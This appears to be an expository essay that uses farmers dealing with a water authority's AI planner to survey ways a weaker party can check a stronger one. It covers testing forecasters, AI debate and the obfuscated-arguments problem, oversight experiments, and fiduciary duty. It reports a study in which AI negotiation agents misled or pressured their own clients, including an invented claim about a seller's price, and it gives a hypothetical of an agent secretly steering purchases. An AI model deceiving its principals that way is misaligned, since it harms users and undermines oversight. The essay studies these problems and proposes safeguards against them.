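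Fines don't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, imagine a tester who pays an expert for a theory and fines him if the test rejects it. Suppose the fee is 1, the fine is 10, and an ignorant expert fails 1 per cent of the time. He would keep 0.9 on average, so he accepts. The fine would have to exceed 100 to deter him, but that would also deter a genuine expert with the same risk of failing. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) offers a partial solution, which is to replace the test with a contract that pays according to what happens. An expert who can still gather information expects more from such a contract than a charlatan does, so some contracts attract only the expert.

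The theorems assume that the tester knows nothing about the process, but the farmers know a good deal about their river. Foster and Vohra describe one test that uses such limited knowledge. If a forecaster can learn the process from data, with less and less left to learn, the tester can require him to name a date by which he will be able to predict long-run frequencies precisely. This test passes informed forecasters and no others. Keeping a test secret helps less than one might expect, because an ignorant forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

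Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a test that no random rule is guaranteed to pass. It requires the expert to provide a complete theory, including what he would have forecast after events that never happened. But Foster and Vohra warn that tests to which the theorem doesn't apply can take an extremely long time to identify an ignorant forecaster.

Faking can also take a lot of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Most tests that a weaker party could run on a stronger one fit that description.

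### Comparing rival forecasters

A second forecaster makes faking much harder. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a test called cross-calibration. For example, the test compares both forecasts with what happened in all the periods when one forecaster put the chance of rising unemployment at 40 per cent and another put it at 30. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of those periods, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster fails.

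A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test no matter what the other forecasters do. A forecaster who doesn't know them is certain to fail when tested alongside one who does, except on a set of possible truths that is small in a technical, topological sense. To pass, he has to stay close to the informed forecaster's predictions in all but finitely many periods, without seeing them in advance.

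Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein published another comparison in the same year, based on how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose that one forecaster put the chance of unemployment rising at 40 per cent in each of 100 periods, the other put it at 30 per cent, and it rose in 40 of them. That record is about ten times as likely under the first forecaster's numbers as under the second's. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises their result as showing that if one forecaster knows the truth, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were also close to the truth. In the second case, failing to identify the informed forecaster hardly matters to a farmer who only wants good forecasts.

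In the valley, the rival might be a university hydrologist or a planning system from another developer. Both forecasters should submit sealed forecasts at the same time, because one who knows the rival's method and the scoring rule is again facing a known test. Using two copies of the same system would be useless because they would never disagree.

The comparison also depends on one of the forecasters being informed. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when no forecaster knows the truth, each can still pass a comparison designed to identify one who does. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their own test that two false experts almost never pass together, but some true experts also fail it.

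### How AI systems compare with human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast short-term public events about as well as the best humans. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. For the leading system, built by the firm Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if both sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15. These results do not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, especially as the human forecasts date from 2024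 and the institute has to extrapolate from them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that baseline. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the humans worked largely alone and updated little, although teams do better, and that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. The company has an interest in the answer, but an independent-minded, pseudonymous analysis supports its criticism. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of 527 ForecastBench entrants had beaten the market prices they were given. The entrants included the superforecasters, so the finding does little to distinguish humans from machines.

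Copying would matter in the valley, where no market trades on the lower well. But ForecastBench also has questions built from data series such as economic statistics, which resemble well levels more than elections do. AI systems perform at least as well on those questions, and seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the July preliminary leaderboard for them.

Comparisons with fresh human forecasts give similar results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), though the four best individuals were all human. In September, an AI won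 a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These contests test systems whose only reward for a forecast is its score, so they don't show how accurate a system's forecasts would be if its owner wanted the water.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

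The farmers mainly want to know what would happen to the valley over decades at 80 per cent. A good record of predicting September well levels is some evidence about that, but nobody knows how much.

Because the question is conditional, the farmers will never learn whether the forecast for 80 was right if they stay at 20. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind superforecasters.

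Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose valleys with high diversion tend to have dry wells. The diversion might have dried the wells, or drought might have dried them and also led the authorities to divert more. The farmers need to know what the diversion itself does. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can't reset a river, which is one reason to try different diversion levels in similar side valleys.

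The other difficulty is that researchers rarely wait decades to score a forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions ForecastBench has resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Short-term scores may also fail to settle a long-term disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were similarly accurate overall, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks the tournament was about.

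The farmers can narrow the gap by asking for milestones. If the authority claims that 80 per cent would lower the wells by only a metre in thirty years, its model must also predict levels for years one, two and five, which the farmers can check. Milestones help with gradual effects, but an aquifer that holds steady for ten years and then fails would meet every milestone until it was too late.

### A limit on the stakes

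A stronger party that plans to cheat only once, when the stakes are highest, will have the same clean record as an honest party until then. More trials don't help, because each one shows only how the party behaves at the stakes tested. The farmers can, however, limit how much the stronger party could gain from a single betrayal.

Suppose that the authority gets a benefit *V* from each season in which the farmers cooperate, and that it values each season at *d* times the one before, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. A lower *d* means that it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. If it cheats today, it gains an extra *G*, and the farmers never cooperate again. It then loses

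*Vd* + *Vd*² + *Vd*³ + … = *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Honesty is the better choice as long as *G* is below this limit, which is 9*V* when *d* = 0.9 and *V* when *d* = 0.5. The limit halves if the farmers would notice a betrayal only half the time, and it is zero in a season that both sides know is the last.

In the valley, agreeing on 30 per cent rather than the present 20 reduces the authority's loss from 60 points to 50, so *V* is 10 points a season. With *d* = 0.9, the authority would lose 90 points if the farmers stopped cooperating. A false forecast that got it 80 per cent for one season would gain it 50 points more than honest dealing, which is less than the 90 it would lose. But if the same forecast got it a permanent canal that the farmers couldn't close, it would have 80 per cent every season without their cooperation, and would lose nothing if they stopped dealing with it.

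The farmers should therefore increase their reliance in steps small enough that the authority would gain less than the limit by cheating at any one of them. Since they can only guess at *d*, they should leave a wide margin. Physical constraints are more dependable than guesses about the authority's patience. A gate that can't pass more than 30 per cent of the river caps what the authority can gain by deceiving the farmers, whatever its plans.

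### Pilots and reversible trials

An institution can apply these ideas by running a pilot, which tries a plan in one place or for a limited time, with a measure of success stated beforehand. The old arrangement returns unless the people affected agree to continue the plan. This default matters because, if the plan continued unless they stopped it, they would have to overcome opposition just to restore the old arrangement.

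Stockholm ran a trial of this kind in 2006, charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city from January to the end of July. Its target, set in advance, was to cut traffic on the busiest roads by 10 to 15 per cent. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the charge stopped in August, which made it hard to explain the drop any other way. Most residents opposed the charge in polls before the trial, but in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. It returned permanently in 2007.

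Residents could judge the result by looking at the streets, without understanding a traffic model. Some may have changed their minds more because they got used to the charge than because of the evidence. Their power was also limited. Most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge, but the final decision belonged to the national government.

A trial shows only what happens while it runs. Traffic responds to a congestion charge within days, but groundwater can take years to respond to a diversion, so a seven-month trial in the valley might show the full benefit of irrigation but end before any damage appears.

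A trial can also become hard to reverse while it is running. If the authority connects new towns to the extra water during the trial, returning to 20 per cent would cut off households that now depend on it. Even though the gates still close, the farmers would find it much harder to refuse. The agreement should ban new connections until the farmers have voted on the results.

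## Checking claims through opposing experts

Some of the authority's claims concern the next thirty years, and no pilot can test them before the farmers vote. The farmers can instead bring in someone who knows as much as the authority and wants to prove it wrong. Suppose a fishing club downstream wants the water left in the river and hires its own hydrologist. The authority's hydrologist says the lower wells will survive a diversion of 80 per cent, and the club's says they won't. The farmers know too little hydrology to tell which is right.

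### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two exchange, their credentials, their interests, their track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Laypeople struggle to judge experts by their arguments, because they can't tell whether most of an expert's statements are true. Goldman thinks a debate can still help indirectly. If the club's hydrologist rebuts every point against him and the authority's hydrologist never offers a rebuttal, the farmers have some reason to think the club's hydrologist knows more, even if they can't judge any of the rebuttals. Quick and fluent answers might also suggest greater knowledge, but a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much.

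An expert's interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies, though companies may also have tested more promising drugs. In the valley, both hydrologists are paid by someone with a stake in the answer, so this evidence doesn't favour either of them.

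Counting how many experts agree can mislead. Suppose a hydrologist predicts dry wells 80 per cent of the time when the wells will run dry and 20 per cent of the time when they won't. Her prediction of dry wells multiplies the odds that they will run dry by 80/20, or 4. A second, equally accurate hydrologist who independently makes the same prediction multiplies the odds by 4 again, for a total of 16. If the second just repeats the first, the total stays at 4. Goldman shows that it also stays at 4 if the second follows the first only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. If ten farmers put the same question to the same AI model, their ten answers may provide little more evidence than one.

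Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Laypeople in the right place can see whether an eclipse happens when an expert said it would, even if they couldn't have predicted it themselves. But the farmers may have no such record for either hydrologist, and a juror can't look up how often each witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, and argues that laypeople facing such conflicts can't reliably reach a better justified judgment.

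### Why opposed interests can help

The farmers have an easier task if the experts hold documents that they can withhold but can't falsify, such as the authority's survey of how far its plan would lower the wells. Suppose the farmers are too trusting to assume the worst when the authority says nothing, and instead assume the average fall, 1.5 metres. Suppose also that the fishing club, which wants them to expect a large fall, has a copy of the survey.

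| Fall shown by the survey | What the farmers believe if only the authority has it | Who publishes it if both have it | What the farmers then believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | Authority | 0 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | Authority | 1 m |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | Club | 2 m |
| 3 m | 1.5 m | Club | 3 m |

With both parties involved, the farmers always learn the true figure, even if they didn't know there was a survey. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informed parties isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

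If the second party were the firm hoping to build the canal, nobody would publish a fall of 2 or 3 metres. The arrangement also fails if only the authority has the survey. The club can warn the farmers that a survey probably exists, but it can't tell them the figure unless it has a right to inspect the authority's files. If the survey came from a faulty gauge, both sides may believe the same wrong number, however much they disagree about the river.

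Opposing parties may also be able to lie. Vaccari (2023) points out that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that they can often misreport at a reasonable cost. The farmers may then get two false reports.

Even honest experts may disclose less when they have competition. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models experts who each hold separate evidence and have to pay to present it. If an expert with moderately good evidence stays silent, the farmers will think worse of his case than the evidence warrants. He might pay to correct them if he were the only expert. When there is a second expert, he expects the other's evidence to move them part of the way towards the truth anyway, so he has less reason to pay. The farmers can lose more from the missing evidence than they gain from the second expert,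 even if the two experts want opposite things.

With a fine for concealing evidence, by contrast, each expert's disclosure gives the other more reason to disclose. An expert who would pay the fine to stay silent is counting on the farmers to think better of his case than he does, and a second expert's evidence will tend to correct them. A fine may be safer for the farmers than a partial subsidy for expert reports, because in the model lowering the cost of disclosure can leave the decision-maker worse off.

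The authority might also pay the club to keep quiet. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends that a manager consulting self-interested agents hear those with opposed interests one after the other, in public. In its model, this is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and as simple as possible. A public meeting at which each hydrologist answers the other would come close to it.

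### How AI debate works

Publishing all the documents doesn't help farmers who can't understand them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes AI debate for situations like this. Two AI systems of similar ability argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who wins. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle what remains.

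In the valley, system A might claim that the lower wells will hold at 80 per cent, based on the river's flow, the farms' demand for water and the speed at which the river refills the ground beneath them. System B disputes only the refill speed. A says the figure comes from measurements at four test wells, and B replies that the measurement from the third well is out of date. A points to an entry in the logbook, and B answers that somebody deepened the well after that entry. The farmers only have to compare two dates, and the system that was wrong about them loses the debate. Because a system can lose the whole debate on one small point, it has a reason to avoid claims it can't defend.

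This narrowing can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose A claims to have done a million-step calculation correctly. A splits the calculation in half and states the result at the midpoint, and B chooses the half it thinks contains an error. They then do the same with that half, and after about twenty splits the judge has only one step to check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a theorem about what this kind of game could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time can grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives it a proof to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes P and is probably larger. With two debaters who both play perfectly, it can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with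 a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. An example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The theorem assumes that the debaters can do any calculation that perfect play requires, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final point. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of that.

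### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Suppose a debater falsely claims that 8,633 is a prime number. If it weren't prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and 92, so the debater splits those numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Its opponent can quickly find the false claim, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. But if the number had several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors, even though a quick test could show that it wasn't prime. Both debaters would know that one of the ten claims was false, but not which one. The honest debater could do little better than guess, and would have to guess again each time the dishonest one split a range further.

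This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, report that such arguments also arose unprompted in earlier experiments by Beth Barnes. The problem is serious for the farmers because the authority's system could break a bad plan into thousands of plausible calculations, and B could not point to any single one as wrong.

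One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the first debater to write out its entire argument in a form a human could judge. This protects an honest opponent but gives up much of the saving from narrowing the dispute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that it also works only for a more limited class of problems.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it picked the right direction, and loses points if it picked the wrong one.

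In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each of the ten subclaims has a 90 per cent chance of being true, because exactly one of them is false. The prover can't tell which one either, so whichever it picks is probably true, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the error in the next round is at most 1 point. The estimator can therefore keep the prover from gaining much by hiding the mistake, even without finding it.

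More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find probabilities in which the prover can't reliably detect errors. The estimator simulates the prover and repeatedly adjusts its estimates wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. The bound on the computing power it needs is modest compared with the prover's if each claim has only a few subclaims, but each extra subclaim multiplies that bound by more than eight.

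The guarantee for true claims is weaker. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold is much less stable, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each step would make the conclusion certain to fail if the errors never coincided.

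The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments. In the valley, this could mean keeping the diversion at 20 per cent when a higher level would have been better for everyone. The farmers may prefer that to accepting a plan that ruins their wells, but they would still miss out on the better outcome. The theory is also recent, and the July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by its definition of stability.

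### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments have used simpler debates, in which two language models argue for a few rounds and the judge then picks an answer. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models and humans answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. In Kenton and colleagues' tests without hidden information, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

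The farmers would want to know what happens as the authority's system gets further ahead of them. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. They measured the gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises their finding that, at a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but succeeded less often in all four games as the stronger system improved.

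Human judges with strong opinions are a separate difficulty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims with judges who held differing beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while advice from a single AI system reduced it by 1.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read or took part in an exchange with AI systems, and chose again. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters had three turns of at most 100 words each, which limited the advantage AI systems get from writing more. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of tests.

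| What the judges used | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, who could be arguing for either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Debate helped, but about two in five judges still chose the wrong answer on a question with two possible answers. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them. The questions also required specialist facts more than long chains of reasoning, so a thirty-year water plan would be harder to judge.

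Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among judges who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, 61.3 per cent of answers were correct. Of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, but only 27.6 per cent of all answers met that threshold. The farmers could use a similar rule to decide when to ask for another round of evidence. Group discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after.

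Giving the judging to a weaker AI system instead would be risky. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent after it read debates. In panels of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. When the judges were different models with different personas, outvoted judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

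People may also go along with an AI system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of human judges who could see the output of a system they knew was usually correct, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not straightforward. The farmers could write down their own answers before seeing either system's, as Carro and colleagues' judges did, so that they at least know whether the debate changed their minds.

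### Experts in court

Judges and jurors also have to decide technical questions that they couldn't investigate themselves. In the United States, each party usually hires its own expert witnesses, and the other side's lawyers question them. In Germany, the court usually appoints the expert. American federal judges can also appoint one, but they rarely do.

Experts whom the parties choose have reasons to look for weaknesses in each other's evidence. They also have reasons to exaggerate. Goldman points out that someone who regularly testifies for defendants has a financial interest in giving strong testimony in the current case, because future work depends on it. A richer party can also afford a better expert. (How weaker parties can get experts of their own is a separate problem.)

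A court-appointed expert has less reason to favour either side, and the jury doesn't have to choose between two confident experts. But if the appointed expert makes a mistake, there may be nobody in the courtroom who can spot it. The expert may also belong to a school of thought that the rest of the profession disputes, and jurors who hear only one expert won't learn of the dispute.

The better arrangement may depend on how much discretion the decision-maker has. Palumbo (2000) argues in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* that the interested parties should gather the information when decision-makers have a lot of discretion and nobody can observe their preferences. That would favour rival experts where a judge has wide discretion, though Kartik and colleagues' result suggests checking what it costs each side to present its evidence.

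American courts also decide which experts a jury may hear. From 1923, under *Frye v. United States*, the test was whether the relevant field generally accepted the scientific principle behind the testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader set of criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Both tests rely partly on other experts' opinions, so they work less well when a whole field shares an error or a bias.

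A court can combine the two systems by appointing a neutral expert to report first and letting an expert for each party question the report in public. In the valley, the neutral hydrologist's report would give the farmers a starting point, and the authority's and the club's hydrologists would have reasons to find its mistakes.

### Accuracy and the weaker party's own judgment

A procedure can give the farmers more accurate answers while leaving them less to decide. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. An authority could cite that result to justify replacing the farmers with AI judges. If the AI judges also chose the diversion level, the farmers would have no part in the decision, even if every answer about the wells was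 correct.

Weighted voting is a milder case. It had the highest accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiments with humans, but it gives confident people more votes. That may be reasonable for judging whether a well will run dry. When people are choosing the diversion level, however, it would take influence from a farmer who is unsure about the forecast but would lose her farm if it were wrong.

The farmers therefore need to separate questions of fact from the choice itself. If the two systems debate which level is best, the debate may come down to comparing two dates in a logbook, and the farmers' verdict on those dates would commit them to 80 per cent. If the systems debate only whether the lower wells would run dry at 80 per cent, the farmers can accept the winner's answer and still weigh it against the irrigation, the road and the risk that the answer is wrong. They should also be able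 to choose which claims are debated. Otherwise the authority could hold fair debates about the road alone and leave the claim about the wells untested.

A neutral expert can preserve the farmers' judgment in the same way, by telling them what each level would do without recommending one. If the expert recommends one and the farmers adopt it because they have no way to question it, the expert has made the choice, even if it is a good one.

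Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Zhu, Lu and Ding propose that AI systems carry out tasks while people keep the ability to verify, steer and replace what the systems do. The systems would explain their output by criteria that a human expert understands, in a form that people could check and contest without redoing the work. For the farmers, that might mean a forecast with its three most doubtful assumptions attached and a button that sends any of them to the club's hydrologist. This would preserve the farmers' judgment only if a successful challenge changed the plan.

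A debate might also help its judges think about the next question, which would matter more to the farmers than one correct verdict. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges about a different aspect of the topic from the one they had read about. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent before the debate, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Judges who answered the question they had just seen debated did about as well, at 57.6 per cent. Some understanding may therefore carry over, but a larger experiment would be needed to find out.

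## Advisers and representatives for the weaker party

The fishing club's hydrologist has good reason to look for mistakes in the authority's forecasts, but he works for people who want the water left in the river, and the farmers want 40 per cent of it. The farmers could hire an adviser to explain the plan, or a representative to negotiate for them.

Any adviser who can keep up with the authority's planning system is far more capable than the farmers, so the farmers can't easily tell whether she is serving them well. They could hire a second adviser to check on the first, but they would be no better at judging the second, a problem called the adviser regress.

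The regress does less harm when the adviser wants roughly what the farmers want. In the cheap-talk model, an authority with a bias of 40 points can tell the farmers nothing useful, and the level they choose has a root-mean-square error of about 29 points. An adviser with a bias of 5 points can reduce that error to about 13 points, even if she is as far ahead of the farmers as the authority's system is.

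To estimate her bias, the farmers can ask who pays her and what she gains if they accept the authority's plan. Their estimate needs to be roughly right, because if they mistook a bias of 40 points for one of 5, they would follow her advice and accept the plan.

### Duties of loyalty

The law tries to bring an adviser's interests closer to the client's by making her a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests before her own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the common-law duty, which covers everything an agent does in that role, so the client doesn't have to foresee every way the agent might cheat.

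The duty also covers losses that the client never notices. Suppose a farmer asks an AI agent for a pump under $2,000, and the company that runs the agent has secretly instructed it to favour a partner's pumps. The farmer gets a working pump within budget and has no complaint. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a user in this position is still harmed under agency law, because the agent didn't get them the full benefit available.

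A court can punish a breach of the duty of loyalty only after someone discovers it, and the client is badly placed to do so. A loyal adviser may also lack skill. A separate duty of care usually requires reasonable competence, but that may be far less than the adviser needs to match the authority's system.

AI systems that talk with users currently owe them no fiduciary duty, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). Developers can still train and test for a similar kind of loyalty. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, define a loyal agent as one that doesn't leak information the other side could exploit and doesn't let the other side's manipulation distort its decisions. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models in conversations where the other party pressed them for information or concessions, and found that the models differed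 sharply. An agent could also fail their test by being so guarded that it refused its own client's reasonable requests.

### Who pays and who can dismiss

If the authority pays the farmers' adviser and can dismiss her, she has a reason not to annoy it. If the farmers have to pay, they may not be able to afford anyone good enough. One solution is public funding, which Canada provided to participants in the Mackenzie Valley pipeline inquiry. Another is to make the stronger party pay for an expert it doesn't control.

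German employment law takes the second route. A works council is an elected body that represents employees to management. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act lets it call in an outside expert when its work requires one, generally at the employer's expense. Employers could previously argue that a council didn't need an expert on AI. The law firm Luther explains in *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* that, since a 2021 amendment, the Act treats an expert as necessary when the employer introduces or uses AI.

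The employer and the council still have to agree on the expert and the fee, so a reluctant employer can cause delay. The Act also doesn't define artificial intelligence, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so an employer could argue that its scheduling software doesn't count.

The expert matters more because the council has other rights. Without them, the council could only use the expert's advice to try to persuade the employer. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to expect claims to information under section 80 and to co-determination under section 87, which means that the employer needs the council's agreement on certain matters. Haipeter et al. (2024) report that co-determination had important effects on the rules for AI at Deutsche Telekom.

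The farmers should be able to dismiss their adviser without the authority's consent. However, clients who can't judge advice may dismiss an adviser for bringing bad news, which gives advisers a reason to tell them what they want to hear.

### Limits on the mandate

The farmers can limit the damage from a poor representative without judging her skill. They lose 20 points at the present diversion of 20 per cent, and would lose the same at 60 per cent. If they forbid her to agree to anything outside that range, she can't leave them worse off than they are now. A range of 30 to 50 per cent limits their loss to 10 points. To set these limits, they need to understand their own losses, which they have to do for the decision anyway.

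A narrow mandate can also rule out good deals. The authority might offer to pay for deeper wells in return for 65 per cent, and a representative bound by the limit would have to refuse the offer or ask for new instructions.

The farmers' limit also has to stay secret. An authority that knows they will accept 60 has no reason to offer them anything better. At 60, its loss would fall from 60 points to 20, while the farmers would gain nothing over the present level. Huang and Chen's definition of loyalty covers this kind of leak.

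### Consulting the client

A representative can bring the final deal back to the client for approval. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, using seven games and eight AI models. In some, an AI agent received its client's preferences in writing and negotiated alone. In others, it had to learn them by talking to the client, played by another AI model, and needed the client's consent to any deal. Some clients gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", either throughout or after a proper first conversation.

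| Client's part in the negotiation | Change in payout compared with no client | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its own client |
|---|---|---|
| Stock replies throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| A first conversation, then stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Clients who approved everything gained nothing from being asked. About half the benefit of an active client came from the conversation before the bargaining started. The benefit was largest when the parties were haggling over one price or sum, and it was not significant in two games where they had to find trades across several goods.

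The last column is more worrying. Misconduct ranged from 1.6 per cent of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it wasn't associated with higher payouts. In one case, an agent urged its client to accept a deal because the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The client couldn't see the agents' conversation and so had no way to catch this. A client who has to sign off should therefore get the full record of the negotiation, or a summary by someone other than the representative.

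The model GPT-5.6 Terra played every client, and the design did not make the clients less capable than their agents. Farmers who could barely follow a negotiation might contribute less to it and be easier to mislead.

### Helping someone decide, and deciding for them

An adviser can end up making the decision she was supposed to help with. Disability law has had to deal with this problem for people who find decisions difficult. Under guardianship, someone else makes the person's decisions, whereas in supported decision-making, as *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* defines it, the person chooses someone to help and keeps the final decision.

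Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which includes the right to make decisions with legal force. *Supported Decision Making in South America* explains that the article also obliges states to provide access to support in using that right, with safeguards suited to the person. A state therefore can't take a decision away from someone just because they find it difficult.

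The committee that monitors the convention goes further, holding that support must replace arrangements in which somebody else decides for the person. Stavert (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, reports continuing disagreement about whether equal treatment requires this. The difficult cases involve people whose wishes nobody can discover, such as a patient in a coma who left no instructions. The committee would have others follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their own view of the person's interests, but another person must still make that interpretation.

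Human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 15 people trained an AI proxy to decide about resuscitation in five imagined illnesses, and they agreed with it 86.7 per cent of the time. These people were well enough to tell the AI what they wanted, and the researchers didn't test it on patients who couldn't, so the result doesn't show that the AI is the better proxy.

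Evaluations of support have mixed results. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles on supported decision-making and the related practice in which clinician and patient decide together. Eight of 13 studies of general psychiatric symptoms found significant improvements. Six studies that compared support with usual care for depression found no significant difference, as did six of the seven controlled studies of quality of life. Several trials were small or had trouble delivering the support as planned.

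Most of these outcomes concern health, which can improve without people having more say, and vice versa. Only two studies measured independence or control. Both reported improvements, but one didn't test whether its result was statistically significant.

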